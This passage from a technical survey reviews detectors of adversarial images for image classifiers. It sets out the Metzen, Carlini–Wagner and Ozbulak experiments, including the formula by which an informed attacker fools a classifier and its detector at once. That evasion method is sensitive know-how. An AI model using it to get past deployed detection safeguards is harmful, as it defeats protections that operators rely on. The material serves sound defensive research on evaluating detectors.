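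For CIFAR-10, Metzen and colleagues used a 32-layer residual network that was 91.3% accurate. They attacked it with the fast and iterative gradient methods and with DeepFool, which estimates where the nearest class boundary lies, steps towards it and repeats until the label changes. They limited the L-infinity change to between 1 and 4 steps on the 0–255 scale, too little for a person to see.

"Detectability" is the detector's accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of genuine and adversarial images, so guessing scores 50%. Detectability was above 80% for every attack that brought the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and above 90% for every attack that brought it below 10%. In general, attacks with a larger $\epsilon$ lowered the classifier's accuracy more but were easier to detect.

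Changes of this size are comparable to those that Gong and colleagues' detector missed at $\epsilon = 0.01$, which is about 2.5 steps on the same scale. Such faint changes can therefore be detected, at least by a detector that has trained on similar ones and can use the classifier's inner layers. But a detectability of 90% is far too low for a usable alarm. If the errors are evenly split, the detector flags 90% of adversarial images and 10% of genuine ones. If one image in a thousand were adversarial, fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

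The best place to attach the detector depended on the attack. A middle layer worked best against the gradient methods, and the deepest position tested worked best against DeepFool. At the middle layer, the network has computed fairly abstract features but still keeps the full resolution of the image. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect would have to compromise on the position or attach several detectors.

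Metzen and colleagues saw the same sensitivity to attack strength as Gong and colleagues had. A detector trained on large changes did poorly on small ones, while one trained on small changes did reasonably well on large ones. Detectors trained on the iterative method also worked on the weaker fast method, but the reverse was not true. Detectors trained on DeepFool did poorly on the other attacks.

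### An attacker who targets both networks

All of those results are for what Metzen and colleagues call a static adversary, who has access to the classifier but not the detector. They also built a dynamic adversary, an informed attacker who uses the gradients of both networks. It extends the iterative method:

$$x'_{n+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big\{x'_n + \alpha\big[(1-\sigma)\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J_{\text{cls}}(x'_n, y)) + \sigma\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J_{\text{det}}(x'_n, 1))\big]\Big\}.$$

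Here $J_{\text{cls}}$ is the classifier's loss for the true label, and $J_{\text{det}}$ is the detector's loss for the label 1, "adversarial". Raising $J_{\text{cls}}$ pushes the classifier towards a wrong label, and raising $J_{\text{det}}$ pushes the detector towards calling the image genuine. The constant $\sigma$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two aims.

With $\alpha = 0.25$, the value they used, and $\sigma = 0.3$, a pixel moves by 0.25 per step when both gradients point the same way. When they conflict, it moves by $0.25 \times (0.7 - 0.3) = 0.1$ in the direction that harms the classifier. If the directions stay the same, a pixel reaches a limit of $\epsilon = 1$ after four steps when the gradients agree and after ten when they conflict. The attack therefore makes changes that serve both aims faster than changes that would make the image easier to detect.

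At $\sigma = 1$ the attacker ignores the classifier and can fool the detector by leaving the image unchanged. Metzen and colleagues therefore counted only altered images that the classifier got wrong, and measured how well the detector separated these from genuine images.

The ordinary detector failed this test. With $\epsilon = 1$, one unit on the 0–255 scale, and $\sigma$ at 0.3 or 0.4, detectability fell close to 50%, the level of random guessing, while the classifier's accuracy stayed below 30%. This result came out in February 2017, two months before Gong and colleagues published their reassuring second-round result. The difference in method may explain the different outcomes, since the dynamic adversary tries to fool both the classifier and the detector at every step.

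In response, Metzen and colleagues proposed dynamic adversary training, which generates adversarial images during training instead of in advance. For each small batch of training images, the dynamic adversary alters each image with probability 0.5, using the detector's current gradient and a value of $\sigma$ drawn at random between 0 and 1. Because the detector keeps changing, the same image is altered differently each time it appears. They worried that training might cycle, with the detector forgetting old attacks as it learned new ones, but in practice it converged without careful tuning.

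The retrained detector kept its detectability above 70% for every value of $\sigma$. This is clearly better than guessing, but if the errors were split evenly between genuine and adversarial images, the detector would still flag almost 30% of genuine images. The test also used the same attack as the training. Metzen and colleagues thought that this kind of training might leave fewer images that fool both networks, and might scatter the rest so irregularly that an attacker following gradients has trouble finding them. The second effect protects only against attackers who search no better than the dynamic adversary does. Carlini and Wagner's retest didn't settle whether this training works, because they attacked a detector trained in the ordinary way.

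### Ten classes of ImageNet

Metzen and colleagues also tried larger images, three years before the ImageNet experiment of Ozbulak and colleagues. They drew ten ImageNet classes at random, including palaces, bees, Persian cats and stone walls, which gave them 10,000 images for training, 2,848 for validation and 500 for testing. For the classifier, they took a VGG16 network already trained on all 1,000 classes and restricted it to these ten. They used few classes to save computing time and to avoid very similar classes, which would have made the attacker's task too easy.

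Detectability was 85% or more for every attack except the iterative L2 attack at $\epsilon = 400$, where the detector did no better than guessing. On the 224 × 224 colour images that VGG16 takes as input, this limit is an average change of about one step per value on the 0–255 scale. A detector trained on the same attack at $\epsilon = 1200$ recognised the $\epsilon = 400$ images with 78% accuracy, so they were detectable and the first detector had failed to learn how. Metzen and colleagues suggest that its training had got stuck in a poor solution. Training had again either worked or got nowhere, this time on large images and with far fewer of them than CIFAR-10 provides.

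They also tested each detector on attacks it had not been trained on. The figures are accuracies on equal numbers of genuine and adversarial images.

| Attack used in training | Fast | Iterative L-infinity | Iterative L2 | DeepFool L2 | DeepFool L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 89% | 84% | 66% | 61% | 80% |
| Iterative L-infinity | 88% | 87% | 74% | 66% | 83% |
| Iterative L2 | 63% | 61% | 90% | 78% | 69% |
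| DeepFool L2 | 84% | 81% | 88% | 85% | 83% |
| DeepFool L-infinity | 89% | 89% | 87% | 81% | 91% |

Detectors were still sensitive to the type of attack on larger images. One trained on the fast method was only 61% accurate against the L2 version of DeepFool. But detectors trained on DeepFool, which had done poorly against other attacks on CIFAR-10, were at least 81% accurate against all of them on ImageNet. The two experiments also used different classifiers, and on ImageNet Metzen and colleagues capped DeepFool's changes at 6 steps per value. Still, a defender who chose a training attack by testing it on CIFAR-10 might have chosen the wrong one for ImageNet.

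This was early evidence that detection can work on large images, but it doesn't show that large images make detection easier, since a detectability of 85% or more is about the same as the CIFAR-10 results. The ImageNet detector had less than a quarter as many training images, and Metzen and colleagues had not tuned its design, so it may have had room to improve. More importantly, they tested it only against static adversaries, not the dynamic adversary that had defeated the ordinary detector on CIFAR-10.

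### Training for unseen attacks

Metzen and colleagues offered an explanation for why such tiny changes are detectable. They start from a hypothesis by Tanay and Griffin, who pictured natural images as a thin sheet in the space of all possible images. The boundary a classifier learns between two classes may lie close to this sheet and almost parallel to it, so a small step off the sheet towards the boundary is enough to change the label. A detector can learn to recognise images that have moved off the sheet in one of these directions.

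A detector can recognise adversarial examples only if attacks select their changes to images in a regular way. Many different changes can fool a classifier on the same image, and an attack that selected among them irregularly would be hard to detect. Metzen and colleagues concluded that the attacks they had tested were regular enough, and that a detector generalises from one attack to another when both select changes in a consistent way. On this account, the detector learns the patterns of particular attacks. The researchers expected that attackers could avoid detection more easily by adding randomness to the selection.

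Later researchers have tried to make detectors less dependent on the attack used in training. *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations with Saliency* (2018) tested a detector on another subset of ImageNet and reported that, as on MNIST and CIFAR-10, training on stronger attacks also worked for detecting weaker ones. *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) still described most existing detectors as tailored to specific attacks or classifiers.

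Wang and colleagues keep the two-output detector but replace its adversarial training images with synthetic ones. They run a common attack such as the fast gradient sign method, subtract the original images to isolate the noise, and estimate the noise's mean and covariance. For each training batch, they randomly shift the mean and covariance and draw new noise from the resulting distribution. They confine this noise to small parts of the image, to imitate localised attacks, and add it to half of the genuine images. The detector learns to distinguish these from the unaltered half. It is thus trained on many variations of the original attack's noise, which is a more systematic version of Gong and colleagues' remedy of mixing two attacks.

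On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.9931 against MI-FGSM, an attack the detector was not trained on. AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen adversarial image a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But MI-FGSM is an iterative variant of the fast gradient sign method, so this is a fairly easy test of generalisation. Wang and colleagues also tested attacks built on generative models. These attacks concentrate their changes in detailed or prominent parts of the picture and had evaded earlier detectors.

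A different approach, used in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025), is to build the detector on networks that have already learned general image features. Trained only on the fast gradient sign method, this detector averaged 99.80% accuracy on other gradient-based attacks. On TIPIM, which the paper groups with physical perturbations, its macro-F1 score (which averages performance over the genuine and adversarial classes) was 84.39%. Training on TI-FGSM instead raised that score to 98.12%, so the choice of training attack still mattered.

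In *FeatureLens*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe detectors trained on raw images as resource-intensive, unstable and poor at generalising. Their detector reduces each image to 51 numbers, most of them statistics of how sharply and in which directions brightness changes, and passes these to a simple classifier with at most about 30,000 parameters. Its accuracy ranged from 97.8% to 99.75% on attacks it had trained on and from 86.17% to 99.6% on others. Eight years after Gong and colleagues' detector, an unfamiliar attack could still lower a detector's accuracy by more than ten percentage points, but no longer to the level of chance.

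## The dismissal by Carlini and Wagner, 2017

In May 2017, Carlini and Wagner published a retest of ten schemes for detecting adversarial examples, taken from the first seven papers to propose such detectors. Three train a neural network as the detector: the extra class of Grosse and colleagues, the binary detector of Gong and colleagues, and the detector that Metzen and colleagues attached to a classifier's inner layers. The other seven use statistics of the image or of the classifier's response to it. Carlini and Wagner did not include the NULL label of Hosseini and colleagues.

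Carlini and Wagner concluded that an attacker can evade all ten detection methods they tested. For the three trained detectors, the strength of their evidence depends on the dataset and on whether the attacker has full, partial or no knowledge of the detector.

### The test

Seven of the ten schemes had no publicly released code, so Carlini and Wagner rebuilt them. Their MNIST classifier was 99.4% accurate. For CIFAR-10, they trained the same kind of residual network as Metzen and colleagues and reached 91.5% accuracy. The rebuilt detectors caught nearly all images made with the fast gradient sign method or JSMA, so errors in the reconstruction are unlikely to explain the later results.

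Carlini and Wagner then switched to their own L2 attack, always with a chosen target label. The fast gradient sign method computes one gradient per image, whereas they ran 10,000 gradient steps for each of 20 values of the constant $c$ when they compared versions of their attack in 2016. Grosse and colleagues later pointed out that such attacks need more computation, but no attack in the 2016 tests took more than a few minutes per image, which would do little to stop someone who wants to get a single picture past a detector.

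The main measure of robustness was the mean L2 distance between the original images and the adversarial ones. The attacker's success rate is not very informative by itself, because this attack has no upper limit on distortion. With enough distortion, an attacker could turn a 7 into an ordinary 3. The classifier would call it a 3 and the detector would accept it, but a person would also see a 3, so it wouldn't be an adversarial example. A detector can therefore be useful even if the attack always succeeds, as long as evading it requires changes that a person would notice.

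### Uninformed attackers

Carlini and Wagner first tested the extra class and the binary detector under favourable conditions, training both on images from the same attack used in the test. On MNIST, the network with the extra class detected 98.5% of the adversarial test images and correctly labelled half of the rest, so fewer than 1% of the attacks worked. The binary detector was 98% accurate. Both schemes also detected targeted attacks after training only on untargeted ones.

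These detectors did much worse on CIFAR-10, where they had to flag 40% of genuine images to detect 70% of adversarial ones. If one image in a thousand were adversarial, fewer than one flag in 500 would be correct. Carlini and Wagner therefore considered the method a failure on CIFAR-10, even when no attacker was trying to evade it.

Gong and colleagues had reported nearly perfect detection on the same dataset. The strength of the attack probably accounts for much of the difference. They had trained and tested their detector on changes of about eight steps per pixel value on the 8-bit scale. On CIFAR-10, the L2 attack typically needs to change pixel values by only about one step, and their detector had missed almost all adversarial images at two to three steps. Training on images with smaller changes, which looked like a possible remedy, did not produce a usable detector here.

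The detector inside the classifier did somewhat better on CIFAR-10, with a detection rate of 81% and a false alarm rate of 28%. These rates give an accuracy of about 77% on a test set with equal numbers of genuine and adversarial images. The same design had detected 99% of adversarial images made with the fast gradient sign method and JSMA.

These figures come from the best detector that Carlini and Wagner managed to train. They found training very difficult and tried several optimisers, settings and starting weights. A better-trained detector might have scored higher, and so might one attached at a different position. They attached theirs after the first residual block, but Metzen and colleagues had found a deeper position best against DeepFool, which also looks for a small change that crosses a class boundary. The CIFAR-10 results show that these detectors failed against an uninformed attacker,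 but they do not show that every such detector would fail.

### Turning two networks into one

An informed attacker needs no new method to evade the extra class, because the defended network is an ordinary classifier with $N+1$ outputs. The L2 attack already searches for an image whose target label scores higher than every other label, including the extra class.

A binary detector is a separate network, so the attacker has two conditions to meet. Carlini and Wagner reduced them to one by defining a function $G$ that behaves like a single classifier with $N+1$ classes. Let $Z_F(x)_i$ be the classifier's logit for class $i$, and let $m(x)$ be the largest of these logits. Let $Z_D(x)$ be the detector's logit, which is positive when the detector considers the image adversarial. Then

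$$G(x)_i = Z_F(x)_i \;\text{ for } i = 1, \dots, N, \qquad G(x)_{N+1} = m(x)\,\big(1 + Z_D(x)\big).$$

The first $N$ outputs are the classifier's logits. The last is the largest of those logits, scaled up if the detector flags the input as adversarial and scaled down if it doesn't.

For example, a classifier with three classes might output logits of 5, 3 and 1. If the detector's score is 0.4, the fourth output is $1.4 \times 5 = 7$, which is the largest of the four, so $G$ assigns the image to the adversarial class. If the score is −0.2, the fourth output is $0.8 \times 5 = 4$. The first class then has the largest output, so $G$ keeps the classifier's label.

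This only works if the largest logit is positive. If the logits are −5, −7 and −9 and the detector score is 0.4, the fourth output is $1.4 \times (-5) = -7$. That is below the largest logit, −5, so $G$ passes an image that the detector flags. Carlini and Wagner do not mention this condition, but an attacker can easily meet it by adding a large enough constant to every logit, which doesn't change the classifier's probabilities or label.

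The attacker now runs the usual L2 attack with $G$ in place of the classifier's logits. With $\kappa = 0$, the attack only has to close the gap between the target's output and that of its strongest rival. Suppose the target is the second class in the example above. The attack might go through stages like these:

| Stage | Classifier's logits | Detector's score | Fourth output of G | Strongest rival to the target | Gap |
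|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5, 3, 1 | 0.4 | 7 | adversarial class | 4 |
| Middle | 4.5, 4, 1 | −0.2 | 3.6 | first class | 0.5 |
| End | 4, 4.6, 1 | −0.1 | 4.14 | none, the target leads | 0 |

The attack first lowers the score of the adversarial class, because the detector is the main obstacle at the start. Once that score is low enough, the attack works against the image's original class. It keeps pushing until the classifier gives the target label and the detector accepts the image. Throughout, the distance term pulls the image back towards the original.

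The second-round attack of Gong and colleagues had only one of the two aims, fooling the detector. The dynamic adversary of Metzen and colleagues had both, but with a fixed balance between them and a fixed limit on how much the image could change. Attacking $G$ instead shifts effort to whichever aim is further from being met.

### Why the form of G matters

Most of the obvious ways to include the detector's output in the attack work badly because a single constant $c$ must balance fooling the networks against staying close to the original image throughout the search. If the gradient of the loss is tiny at the beginning and large at the end, no value of $c$ suits both stages.

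Carlini and Wagner had measured this problem in 2016. For a loss built on probabilities, the average gradient was about $2^{-20}$ at the genuine image and $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial example. A constant large enough to start the search is therefore about half a million times too large near the adversarial example, and the attack moves quickly towards any wrong answer, regardless of its distance from the genuine image. Logits change almost linearly between the two images, which avoids the problem. On the same MNIST networks with random targets, attacks using the gap between the target class and the highest-scoring other class succeeded 100% of the time when the gap was computed from logits and 44% when it was computed from probabilities.

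They designed $G$ to be mostly linear for this reason. The same formula failed against another of the ten schemes, by Feinman and colleagues, which randomly switches off parts of the classifier and flags an image if the outputs vary. When Carlini and Wagner put that variation into $G$, the detector still flagged 60% of the images. They traced the failure to computing the variation from probabilities. They replaced the combined function with the average loss over several copies of the network, each with random parts switched off, and then succeeded 98% of the time.

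A researcher who had stopped after the first attempt would have reported that the detector was fairly robust. Any detector that survives an informed attack designed by its inventors may likewise be less robust than it appears.

### Informed attackers

The informed attacks succeeded on every MNIST image against both the extra class and the binary detector. They also completely defeated the detector inside the classifier on CIFAR-10. The table gives the mean L2 distance to the adversarial examples with and without each detector.

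| Detector | Dataset | Distance without detector | Distance with detector | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 | 10% |
| Binary detector on pixels | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 | 13% |
| Extra class and binary detector | CIFAR-10 | not reported | not reported | under 5% |
| Detector inside the classifier | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 34% |

The increase in L2 distortion from 2.05 to 2.31, if spread evenly over the 784 values of an MNIST image, raises the change per value from about 19 to 21 steps on the 8-bit scale. A person who didn't notice the smaller change would hardly notice the larger one. So although the binary detector was 98% accurate against an attacker who didn't know about it, one who did could evade it with only slightly more distortion.

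On CIFAR-10, the extra class and the binary detector were already poor at recognising images from this attack. The informed attacker therefore had less to evade, which may explain the smaller increase.

The 34% increase for the detector inside the classifier is small in absolute terms. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the change grows from about 0.8 steps to 1.0, and Carlini and Wagner report that the resulting images are still indistinguishable from the originals. The dynamic adversary of Metzen and colleagues had made changes of about the same size, at most one step per value, or an L2 distance of at most 0.217. It had pushed the ordinary detector close to chance, so two groups using different attacks reached the same result.

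An attack on $G$ counts an image as accepted when the detector's logit is below zero, which means the detector gives a probability under 50% that the image is adversarial. A defender could set a stricter threshold, but this would cause more false alarms. The attacker can respond by subtracting the new threshold from the detector's score inside $G$, as Carlini and Wagner did with the randomised scheme. They do not report how much a stricter threshold would have increased the distance for the trained detectors. On MNIST, where the detectors separated ordinary attacks well, the increase might have been more than 13%.

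*GAT*, a later paper that proposes a detector made of one binary classifier per class, sums up the 2017 result by describing detection methods as valid only when the attacker doesn't know about them. On CIFAR-10, however, the trained detectors tested in 2017 performed badly even against an attacker who was unaware of them.

### Partly informed attackers

Real attackers may not have the detector's parameters. To test whether keeping them secret would help, Carlini and Wagner split the training set in half and used each half to train a network with an extra class. The attacker had full access to one network and used it to make adversarial examples, while the other network represented the defender's.

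As a baseline, they ran the same experiment on two networks without the extra class. The attack transferred 98% of the time, at a mean distance of 5.1. With the extra class, the rate was the same and the mean distance was 5.3. They report identical results for the binary detector.

The distances are more than twice those of the informed attack, because the attacker has to aim for a wide margin to make the images transfer. At a distance of 5.3, the changes may well be visible, since Carlini and Wagner wrote about one of the other schemes that people begin to notice the manipulation of MNIST digits at 3.81. Keeping the parameters secret would therefore help a defender, but nearly all of that benefit is available without a detector. Attacking the network alone by transfer already takes a distance of 5.1, so the detector adds only 4%.

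Grosse and colleagues had found the opposite on MNIST, where JSMA images transferred to their network less than 7% of the time, even when they were made on a substitute trained on the same data. But JSMA stops as soon as the label changes, without building up a margin, and Grosse and colleagues let it change at most 80 pixels. The difference between the two results therefore reflects the attacks more than the defence.

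In the test of the detector inside the classifier, the attacker knew the classifier but not the detector. Images that barely fooled one detector also fooled a second one 84% of the time. Images made to fool the first detector by a wider margin fooled the second 98% of the time, but were 28% further from the originals. Carlini and Wagner say they ran this test on MNIST, but elsewhere they treat this detector as a defence for CIFAR-10 only, so it isn't clear which dataset the figures describe.

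### Lessons from the other detectors

Carlini and Wagner wrote that the least effective of the ten schemes were those that used another neural network to find adversarial examples. They argued that if an attacker can fool one network, it makes sense that he can fool two. The ranking is a little harsh, because another scheme, which blurs the image before classifying it, did not increase the informed attacker's distance at all. But the trained detectors did far worse than the best scheme, which used randomisation. It raised the distance from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST and made it about five times as large on CIFAR-10.

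Carlini and Wagner also criticised detectors that work directly on pixels, such as the binary detector of Gong and colleagues. They considered these detectors too simple, because the purpose of a neural network classifier is to extract more meaningful features from the pixels. This argument applies better to linear detectors than to Gong and colleagues' detector, which is itself a neural network and can extract its own features. The CIFAR-10 results are better evidence against that detector than this argument is.

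Their other main lesson was that a result on MNIST may not hold on CIFAR-10. For example, a detector by Hendrycks and Gimpel used principal component analysis, which describes each image as a sum of patterns, ordered by how much the images in a dataset vary along them. On MNIST, the last patterns contributed far more to adversarial images than to genuine ones. Carlini and Wagner found that these patterns consist almost entirely of pixels near the edge of the picture. Genuine MNIST digits sit in the centre of a blank frame, so their edge pixels are nearly always zero. A typical attack changes these pixels slightly, and the detector was in effect picking up those changes. On CIFAR-10, where pictures fill the frame, the difference between adversarial and genuine images disappeared.

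A network trained to tell genuine digits from altered ones could easily learn the same cue. This might explain why the extra class and the binary detector did so well on MNIST against an uninformed attacker and so badly on CIFAR-10. It would also fit how easy they were to evade, since an attacker can leave the margin blank and still alter the middle of the picture, where the digit is. Carlini and Wagner did not check which features the trained detectors used, so this is a guess.

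Another scheme by Feinman and colleagues flags an image if its features in the classifier's last inner layer are unlike those of training images with the same label. On MNIST it was the most effective defence of the ten, with a distance of 3.81. On CIFAR-10 it was useless, because 80% of the adversarial images looked more typical of their new class than the original images had of theirs.

### Rules for testing a detector

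Carlini and Wagner ended with recommendations for anyone who proposes a defence:

- Test it against the strongest known attacks. The fast gradient sign method and JSMA will do as a first check only.
- Show that an informed attacker fails. This means building a smooth function that is lowest when an image fools both classifier and detector, and minimising it with a strong iterative attack.
- Report the detection rate and the false alarm rate, including at least the detection rate at a false alarm rate of 1%.
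- Use more datasets than MNIST.
- Publish the code.

The third rule is needed because detectors with the same accuracy can behave very differently. On a balanced test set, a detector that catches 20% of adversarial images and never raises a false alarm is 60% accurate. A detector that catches 90% but also flags 70% of genuine images has the same accuracy. A defender could use the first as one safeguard among several, but the second would reject most images from legitimate users.

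According to Carlini and Wagner, most of the papers they examined followed none of these rules. That is too severe for the trained detectors. Gong and colleagues released their code and tested on three datasets. Metzen and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet, and built an informed attacker. Grosse and colleagues reported false alarms. None of the three followed every rule, and they neglected the first one most often.

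The retest itself doesn't fully meet the third rule. It reports no false alarm rates for the trained detectors on MNIST, and its CIFAR-10 detection rates are for false alarm rates of 28% and 40%. The detection rates at a 1% false alarm rate must have been lower, but how much lower is unknown.

Carlini and Wagner thought CIFAR-10 was a reasonable test dataset for the time being, but that harder datasets such as ImageNet might become necessary as defences improved.

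### Which results could depend on the dataset

The results for uninformed attackers clearly depend on the dataset, since the same detectors worked on MNIST and failed on CIFAR-10. They give no basis for predicting what would happen on ImageNet. Larger images give a detector more pixels to find a pattern in, and a bigger training set might fix the unstable training seen in the CIFAR-10 detectors. If a detector reliably caught the L2 attack on ImageNet with a low false alarm rate, it would overturn this part of the dismissal without contradicting the 2017 measurements.

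The informed attack does not depend on image size. It needs only the gradients of the classifier and the detector, which an attacker who has the parameters can also compute for ImageNet networks. Better training data would not prevent this. Good performance against an uninformed attacker does not show that a detector can resist the informed attack either, because the MNIST detectors performed well against the former and still increased the distance by only 10% to 13% against the latter.

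Carlini and Wagner searched for nearby images that fool both networks and found them on two datasets of small pictures, with extra distortion ranging from under 5% to 34%. They did not prove that such images always exist. On larger images, the extra distortion could be higher or lower. It would reverse the verdict only if it were high enough for people to notice the changes, and measuring it requires an informed attack on a large-image detector.

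Transfer also depends on the data. The partly informed attacker needs a substitute that resembles the defender's network, and in the MNIST experiment he had one trained on an equally large and equally good half of the same dataset. An attacker on ImageNet would need far more images and computing time to train such a substitute, and his examples might transfer less often.

Carlini and Wagner ran none of these tests on ImageNet. Li and Li had evaluated a detector on ImageNet, but Carlini and Wagner tested it only on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They cited evidence that ImageNet classifiers are even easier to attack, though that evidence came from classifiers without detectors.

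## The case against small datasets and the ImageNet experiment of 2020

In 2020, Ozbulak, Gasparyan, De Neve and Van Messem tested detectors on ImageNet against uninformed attackers. The test is the last part of *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, a paper mostly about the mathematics of attacks. They argue that researchers wrongly called adversarial retraining ineffective after testing it on unsuitable data. MNIST images have no colour, CIFAR images are too small, and the experiments used too few images. On ImageNet, their best detector for a mixture of attacks caught 97% of adversarial images and wrongly flagged 1% of genuine ones.

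### How well the objection fits the 2017 results

Missing colour doesn't explain the MNIST results. The detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested on MNIST caught about 98% of the images from an attacker who didn't know about the detector, but failed against one who did. An informed attacker follows the gradients of both the classifier and the detector, and can do so with grey pixels as well as coloured ones.

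The small size of the images is a more plausible explanation for the failure on CIFAR-10. The same detectors did badly on that dataset even when nobody was trying to evade them, and Carlini and Wagner had no results from larger images to show that the weakness was general.

The complaint about the number of images is harder to accept. MNIST has 60,000 training images and CIFAR-10 has 50,000. ImageNet has about 1.28 million, but Ozbulak and colleagues used the 50,000 validation images instead to train their detectors to recognise adversarial images.

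### Li and Li's detector and its retest

The objection is stronger for another detector that Carlini and Wagner dismissed. Li and Li (2016) designed it for ImageNet classifiers in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*. Like a binary detector, it learns from labelled genuine and adversarial images, but it uses support vector machines (SVMs) instead of a second neural network. SVMs are simple classifiers that draw a boundary between two groups of points.

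Li and Li first tried principal component analysis on one layer of a classifier. Many adversarial images had extreme values in the last components, which matter least to the classifier. A detector built on them was more than 99% accurate, but Li and Li abandoned it because an attacker who knew about it could remove the extreme values without spoiling the attack.

They then looked for features that were harder to control. Each filter in a convolutional layer turns the input into a small picture, and the detector summarises the distribution of values in that picture by its minimum, maximum, quartiles and average principal-component values. The first SVM uses the first layer's summaries, clears the images it classifies as genuine with high confidence and passes the rest on. The next SVM also uses the second layer's summaries, and so on. The cascade flags an image only if no stage clears it.

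Li and Li trained the detector on 2,000 adversarial images from the L-BFGS attack and 45,000 genuine ones. On 2,000 new adversarial images and 5,000 new genuine ones, it was 90.7% accurate with VGG-16 as the classifier and 83.4% with AlexNet. A detector that labelled every image genuine would have been 71% accurate. They also trained and tested a version for ResNet-50 on DeepFool images, and its AUROC was above 0.9.

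Carlini and Wagner retested this design with their own attack, but only on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The first SVM detected 62% of adversarial images on MNIST, with a false alarm rate of 37%, and 56% on CIFAR-10, with a false alarm rate of 40%. They report that the full cascade flagged 92% of genuine MNIST images and 98% of genuine CIFAR-10 images as adversarial.

Those last figures may come from a different way of combining the stages. Carlini and Wagner describe a cascade that rejects an image if any stage rejects it, whereas Li and Li reject an image only if every stage does. Suppose three independent stages each have a detection rate of 62% and a false alarm rate of 37%. The first rule would flag 75% of genuine images. The second would flag only 5%, but it would catch only 24% of adversarial images. Li and Li therefore set each stage to pass 97% or 98% of adversarial images to the next.

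A cascade can also be useful when an early stage is weak. In Li and Li's own tests with AlexNet, the earliest single layer they report was only 57.5% accurate, but the cascade reached 83.4%. The retest is therefore weak evidence about how this detector performs on ImageNet, although Li and Li's results don't show that it would have detected Carlini and Wagner's attack there.

### Four ways of making adversarial images

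Ozbulak and colleagues made their adversarial images with four attacks. Each starts from a genuine image $X_0$, aims for a chosen wrong class $c$ and repeats the step

$$X_{n+1} = \zeta\,(X_n + \alpha P_n).$$

Here $P_n$ is the change, $\alpha$ sets its size, and $\zeta$ keeps the pixels in their valid range. The attacks differ in the loss function that supplies $P_n$:

- The cross-entropy attack raises the probability of class $c$, using the loss that Ozbulak and colleagues associate with L-BFGS.
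- The cross-entropy sign attack keeps only the sign of that change for each pixel, as the iterative fast gradient sign method does.
- The logit attack raises the logit of class $c$ and ignores the other classes.
- The multi-target logit attack also lowers the strongest rival's logit, as Carlini and Wagner's attack does. It aims for a lead of $\kappa = 20$.

The cross-entropy attack slows down as it succeeds. Write $g_m$ for the logit of class $m$ and $p_m$ for its probability. The direction that lowers the cross-entropy loss is

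$$P_n = \sum_{m \neq c} p_m\,\big(\nabla_x g_c - \nabla_x g_m\big).$$

The weights $p_m$ add up to $1 - p_c$, so their sum falls from 0.99 to 0.01 as the classifier's probability for the target class rises from 1% to 99%. At 99%, the attack almost stops changing the image. The sign version keeps moving pixels by a full step until the computed gradient reaches exactly zero. The logit attacks don't have this limit and can keep increasing the target's score.

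These differences affect how much each attack alters an image. In a separate experiment on 1,000 images, Ozbulak and colleagues scaled every step to add the same total change. The cross-entropy attack then took an average of 55 steps to reach the target label, compared with 116 for the sign version. It also required the least total L2 distortion of the four attacks. Earlier detectors had missed small changes, so one would expect its images to be the hardest to detect.

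All four attacks differ somewhat from the ones that inspired them. L-BFGS and Carlini and Wagner's attack penalise distance from the original image and search for the smallest change that works, whereas the formula used here only keeps pixels in range. Reaching a lead of 20 also takes more distortion than just changing the label. The multi-target images are therefore probably easier to detect than the near-minimal ones that had evaded the CIFAR-10 detectors. The paper doesn't give the distortion of the images used to train and test the detectors, so the size of this advantage is unknown.

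### Training the detectors on ImageNet

Ozbulak and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet. They used each of the four losses on all 50,000 validation images, which gave them 200,000 adversarial images.

For the detectors, they took five other networks already trained to classify the ImageNet training photographs: AlexNet, VGG-16, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-152. They replaced each network's last layer with a new one that had two outputs, genuine and adversarial. The result is a larger, pretrained version of Gong and colleagues' binary detector. They left out the ImageNet training photographs at this stage because the networks had already been trained on them.

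In the single-attack runs, each detector was trained on 47,500 genuine images and their adversarial counterparts from one attack, then tested on the other 2,500 pairs. Each cell shows the detection rate, then the false alarm rate.

| Loss used in the attack | AlexNet | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 30% / 12% | 79% / 20% | 90% / 6% | 90% / 8% | 94% / 4% |
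| Cross-entropy sign | 94% / 10% | 96% / 3% | 99% / 2% | 99% / 1% | 99% / 1% |
| Logit | 94% / 6% | 96% / 5% | 97% / 2% | 99% / 2% | 99% / 1% |
| Multi-target logit | 75% / 26% | 91% / 10% | 96% / 5% | 96% / 4% | 97% / 2% |

ResNet-152 had an overall accuracy between 95% and 99%, depending on the attack. As expected, the cross-entropy images were the hardest to detect, followed by the multi-target images. AlexNet caught only 30% of the cross-entropy images. But Ozbulak and colleagues point out that these images are less likely to transfer to other networks, and that defences that blur the image are more likely to undo them.

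The mixed runs put all four kinds of adversarial image into one class. Ozbulak and colleagues balanced the 200,000 adversarial images with 200,000 genuine ones, using the 50,000 validation images and 150,000 from ImageNet-10K, a larger collection. They trained on 380,000 of these 400,000 images and tested on the other 20,000.

| Images in the mixed test | AlexNet | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-152 |
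|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, detected | 53% | 83% | 95% | 92% | 93% |
| Cross-entropy sign, detected | 76% | 97% | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| Logit, detected | 71% | 95% | 98% | 97% | 99% |
| Multi-target logit, detected | 52% | 84% | 96% | 93% | 94% |
| All adversarial images, detected | 64% | 90% | 97% | 95% | 97% |
| Genuine images, falsely flagged | 19% | 6% | 7% | 5% | 1% |

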